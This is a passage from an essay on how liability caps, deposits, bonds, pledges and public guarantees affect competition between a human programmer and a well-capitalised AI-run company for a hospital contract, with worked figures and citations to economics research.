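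Other customers refuse to deal at any price with anyone who cannot cover the whole loss. ENR's *Bonds on Big Projects Often Fall Short of Full Contract Value* reports that such demands have in effect priced potential bidders out of large American construction projects. Some states have responded by accepting bonds for a quarter or a third of the project's cost.

The programmer could meet the hospital's demand for full cover by buying a $500,000 insurance policy. The expected loss is $50,000, so an insurer that adds 20% for its expenses and profit would charge $60,000, which is everything the programmer has. An insurer that adds 40% would charge $70,000, the same as the company's total. If the premium is between $60,000 and $70,000, the programmer is still the cheaper bidder but can't pay for the policy before starting work. Shavell points out that compulsory insurance can shut people out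 in this way even when their activity is worth more than the harm it risks, because the income from it may arrive only afterwards.

An AI-run company could also lower its cost of capital by replacing separate deposits with a shared fund. If it ran 100 such jobs at once, separate deposits would tie up $50 million, while a shared fund of $10 million could pay for 20 failures. If failures were independent, fewer than one in 1,000 such batches would have more than 20. The cost of capital would fall to $4,000 a job, and the total cost to $54,000 a job, if customers accepted the shared fund. But agents built on the same model may all make the same mistake in the same week, which would exhaust the fund.

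Finally, AI agents may be better at the job. With a separate deposit for each job, the company becomes cheaper than the programmer once its risk of a mistake falls below 6%. Changing liability law would not remove that advantage, because it comes from skill.

### When having little to lose wins the contract

If the hospital ignored the risk and took the lowest price, the programmer's cap would be an advantage, because the programmer could bid $206,000 against the company's $270,000.

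*Wild Bids. Gambling for Resurrection in Procurement Contracts* (Calveras, Ganuza and Hauk, 2003) studies this problem in construction. In its model, firms bid for a project before anyone knows what it will cost. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be $900,000 or $1.1 million. A firm with at least $100,000 can cover the loss if the cost is high, and will not bid below $1 million. A firm with $40,000 will bid as low as $940,000, because if the cost is high it can close and lose only its $40,000. A firm with nothing will bid $900,000. The firm with the least money therefore wins, and the customer has to find someone else to finish the work if the cost turns out to be high.

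More competition makes this worse. If one firm in five is weak, the chance of at least one weak bidder is 67% with five bidders and 89% with ten. Calveras and colleagues cite figures showing that more than 80,000 American contractors went bankrupt between 1990 and 1997, leaving unfinished projects with liabilities of more than $21 billion. In a separate model, Ganuza finds that stricter liability can backfire in such contests by making firms that are both poorer and less efficient more likely to win.

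AI-run companies can use the same tactic. A company with $10,000 expects to pay the hospital only $1,000, so it could underbid the programmer by $5,000 if price alone decided the contest. Setting up many such companies could be cheap. The third premise is therefore wrong as a general claim, because an AI agent's promise is limited by its principal's liability cap. Even an A-corp has a cap, and Arbel and colleagues expect people to use A-corps partly to keep AI agents away from the rest of their property. The company in the tender made a stronger promise than the programmer because it had $500,000 and chose to deposit it.

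### How much of the gap comes from the law

Suppose the programmer also has $40,000 of home equity that creditors cannot touch, and could spare $20,000 a year from future earnings if no discharge were available. The $440,000 shortfall then has three parts:

| Reason the hospital cannot collect | Amount |
|---|---|
| The law protects the home | $40,000 |
| Discharge protects ten years of spare income | up to $200,000 |
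| The programmer does not have the money | at least $200,000 |

The second figure is generous because it ignores interest, the cost of collecting for ten years, and the chance that the programmer would earn less if creditors took every spare dollar. So a large part of the shortfall would remain even if the law protected nothing from creditors. The cap makes no difference on a job where the most anyone could lose is $60,000.

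The careful programmer who lost because the hospital could not see their skill has a different problem. Unlimited liability would help them only if they had enough wealth to pay a large claim, while a reliable record of past work could help at once. Reid and colleagues suggest systems that show customers how an AI agent has behaved, but note that an agent could return under a new identity unless the system prevents it. A programmer with twenty years of work under one name has an advantage over such an agent.

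Customers' doubts about AI can also outweigh a deposit. *Law at the Speed of AI* says that a government or defence buyer may exclude an organisation that cannot show who is accountable for its agents' actions. It also cites a 2025 survey by the consulting firm Capgemini, which covered 1,500 organisations with revenue above $1 billion and found that trust in fully autonomous agents had fallen from 43% to 27% in a year. Agents have improved a great deal since, so the figures may be out of date.

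### People who work through companies or AI agents

Most people work for an employer, and a customer harmed by an employee's mistake can usually collect from the employer. So the cap matters mainly to people who borrow or do business in their own name.

Some programmers can form companies. Ten who put in $50,000 each could post the same deposit as the AI-run company, at the same cost of $20,000. They could also use AI agents to run their tests, or bid through an agent that has to stay within limits the customer can check. The AI-run company has human owners too, so the competition is partly between people with capital and people without it.

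New methods may make small bidders easier to trust. Reid and colleagues describe ways for an agent to prove that its principal has enough money without revealing the balance. Ciliberto and colleagues think enforceable limits could let people and small organisations use service providers whose systems they cannot inspect. The programmer could then hire a more capable AI agent than the programmer could safely supervise alone.

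These devices help only those who can use them. Chan and colleagues warn that when AI agents become better at cooperating with each other, people outside their agreements may lose, including those who are less able to use the technology. If the purchasing agents of twenty hospitals agree to consider only suppliers whose deposits software can verify within a second, none of them will look at the programmer's offer, even if it is the cheapest for all twenty. Unlimited personal liability would not help the programmer, because the agents would not accept a court judgment that takes two years to collect as a deposit.

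Safeguards for people who act through agents can also slow them down. Reid and colleagues recommend that an agent get its principal's explicit approval before an irreversible or high-value deal, and that contracts allow time to cancel such deals. Both would protect the programmer from an agent that misunderstood its instructions. But if the programmer has three days to cancel, the hospital cannot rely on the deal until those days have passed, and it may instead hire a rival that is bound immediately.

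### Whether the gap grows

Losing one tender doesn't show that people will lose ground *over time*. That could happen if the company used its profit to fund more deposits and win more contracts, while the programmer earned nothing and spent the $60,000. The programmer would then have even less to offer next time.

Once the company has deposited $500,000, more money does not make its promise to the hospital any stronger for that job. Extra wealth does let it take on more jobs at once, which could leave fewer for the programmer. If many AI-run companies have plenty of capital, competition should push their prices down, so customers, including people, would receive much of the benefit. People may therefore gain from lower prices even while they lose out as sellers.

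The risk that a company's AI agent makes a mistake may matter more than the company's wealth, because AI agents are improving quickly. If people lose such contracts to AI agents in future, it will be hard to tell how much liability contributed.

### Letting people waive their protections

One response is to let the programmer pledge the protected $40,000 of home equity. In the original tender, this would reduce the discount from $44,000 to $40,000 and raise the expected payment from $6,000 to $10,000. The two would still total $50,000, and the programmer could now lose the home. Pledging the equity would not make the $15,000 tests worthwhile either, because that requires the programmer to have $150,000 at stake, and the pledge would bring the amount to only $100,000.

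A waiver is more useful for showing a customer or lender that one is a good risk, but one party's waiver can pressure others to waive too. Aghion and Hermalin (1990), in *Legal Restrictions on Private Contracts Can Enhance Efficiency*, explain why borrowers may pledge more than is good for them. If lenders see refusing to pledge a home as a sign of bad risk, even good borrowers may pledge theirs to avoid looking risky.

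Suppose people each borrow $90,000, and the lender charges a fee at the start equal to its expected loss. Four-fifths are careful borrowers with a 10% chance of failing, and the rest are careless borrowers with a 20% chance. A borrower who fails repays nothing, and the lender takes whatever the borrower pledged. Losing a home costs its owner twice what the lender gets from it, because of the upheaval. Each borrower's expected cost is the fee plus the expected loss from the pledge:

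| | Careful borrower | Careless borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may pledge protected property | $10,800 | $10,800 |
| Careful borrowers pledge $30,000 | $12,000 | $18,000 |

The race starts when one careful borrower pledges $10,000. This lowers that borrower's cost to $10,000, which is an $8,000 fee plus $2,000 for a 10% chance of a loss that feels like $20,000. The same pledge would bring a careless borrower's cost to $12,000, so the lender can believe that whoever makes it is careful.

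As other careful borrowers follow, those who pledge nothing are increasingly likely to be careless, and their fee rises towards $18,000. Careless borrowers are now tempted to copy the $10,000 pledge, so careful ones have to pledge more to distinguish themselves. Pledges stop rising at about $30,000, where copying would cost a careless borrower as much as admitting to being careless. Both groups are then worse off than under the ban, but a careful borrower who withdrew the pledge would have to pay the $18,000 fee.

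A ban on pledging does not always help. If half the borrowers were careless, the common fee would be $13,500, and careful borrowers would prefer to pledge. Aghion and Hermalin also find that restrictions do not help when the less informed lender has the bargaining power. They admit that their model leaves out the risk that protected borrowers will take less care.

Competition from AI agents weakens the case for a ban in one respect. A ban stops careful people from outbidding each other with pledges, but the company behind an AI agent can still post a deposit. If a careful programmer and that company compete for a hospital's work, the company can reassure the hospital completely, while the programmer has no similar way to stand out.

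Evidence from the United States suggests that people often did not know what they were giving up. In 1984 the Federal Trade Commission banned lenders under its authority from including waivers of exemption in consumer credit contracts. Its explanation in the Federal Register (1984) also covers the confession of judgment, a related clause that let a creditor win a case without prior notice to the debtor or a hearing. Surveys had found this clause in 3.7% to 30% of the contracts they covered. It was often written in obscure language and small print, and the Commission concluded that debtors did not know they had agreed to it. If a borrower agrees to a clause without noticing it, the lender learns nothing from that agreement about how careful the borrower is.

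The same rule limits pledges of household goods. The Commission found that these pledges did families great harm and brought lenders little benefit. According to FindLaw's *The Credit Practices Rule*, the rule does not cover business credit. It would therefore not protect the programmer when borrowing for work, though bankruptcy law might.

### Requiring bonds or insurance for AI agents

Another response is to make AI agents carry enough money or insurance to pay for their mistakes. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes three ways to cover losses. The agent's creator or operator could be fully liable, every agent could be required to carry insurance priced according to its record, or agents could deposit cryptocurrency. The paper recommends relying on the creator or operator at first and moving gradually to insurance and deposits. As with the "digital peculium", customers would be worse off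 if these replaced the operator's full liability.

The programmer would benefit mainly from protection against AI-run companies with almost no money. A company with $10,000 could no longer win on price by leaving the customer with the loss. The rule would not affect the well-funded company in the tender, which has already deposited $500,000.

There is some evidence that bonds improve performance. In *Supplier Selection and Contract Enforcement*, Giuffrida and Rovigatti (2022) studied US government contracts from 2005 to 2015, using a change in the contract size at which construction firms needed a bond. Requiring a bond reduced delays by 10.5% and extra costs by 3.7%. They estimated the saving, after premiums, at about 4% of the federal construction budget. Their results suggest that bonds helped partly because sureties choose contractors carefully and monitor their work.

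Insurers may find it harder to do this for AI agents. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) notes that proposals for insuring agents, including shared pools and public support, do not explain how to estimate losses. Insurers would need to know how an agent's behaviour and setting affect what a customer could lose. If they cannot observe how carefully a company runs its agents, a minimum asset requirement can work better than compulsory insurance, as Shavell finds, because the company keeps its own money at stake.

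The right size of the requirement is also uncertain. Calveras and colleagues conclude that the American practice of requiring a bond for the full contract price can be excessive. But Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, find that it can be best to exclude everyone who could not pay in full from activities where care reduces the size of the harm instead of its likelihood. This stricter rule might suit an AI agent that controls a chemical plant better than one that books hotel rooms.

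If lawmakers applied such a rule to every bidder, it could shut out the programmer as well. Many people believe that bonds already keep women- and minority-owned firms out of public construction, so governments have relaxed bonding requirements in some programmes. *Playing It Safe or Playing Favorites* finds that neither side of that debate has offered much evidence.

### Public guarantees for people

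A government could instead guarantee the $440,000 that the programmer cannot pay. The hospital would be fully covered, and the programmer would keep the legal protections without having to pledge more than others. The expected cost to the government would be $44,000 per job.

If the government charged the programmer $44,000, the programmer's total would stay at $50,000, so the guarantee would not make the programmer cheaper in the original tender. It would help with customers who insist on full cover. If the government collected its fee from the hospital's final payment, the programmer would also avoid having to pay an insurer upfront.

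A free guarantee would be a $44,000 subsidy to the programmer, who could then bid $206,000 for a promise as complete as the company's. That would beat even a company with only a 1% risk of a mistake, which would still need to charge $225,000, so taxpayers would be paying for a worse service.

Neither version gives the programmer a reason to run the tests. With only $60,000 at stake, testing still takes $15,000 worth of effort to save the programmer $6,000, and the hospital now has less reason to check. The government could agree to pay only if the programmer had followed an agreed testing plan, or it could back a private surety that bore part of each loss and so had a reason to inspect the work. The second arrangement resembles the SBA's guarantees for small builders. The surety would probably turn away some programmers it thought too risky, including a few who would have done the job well.
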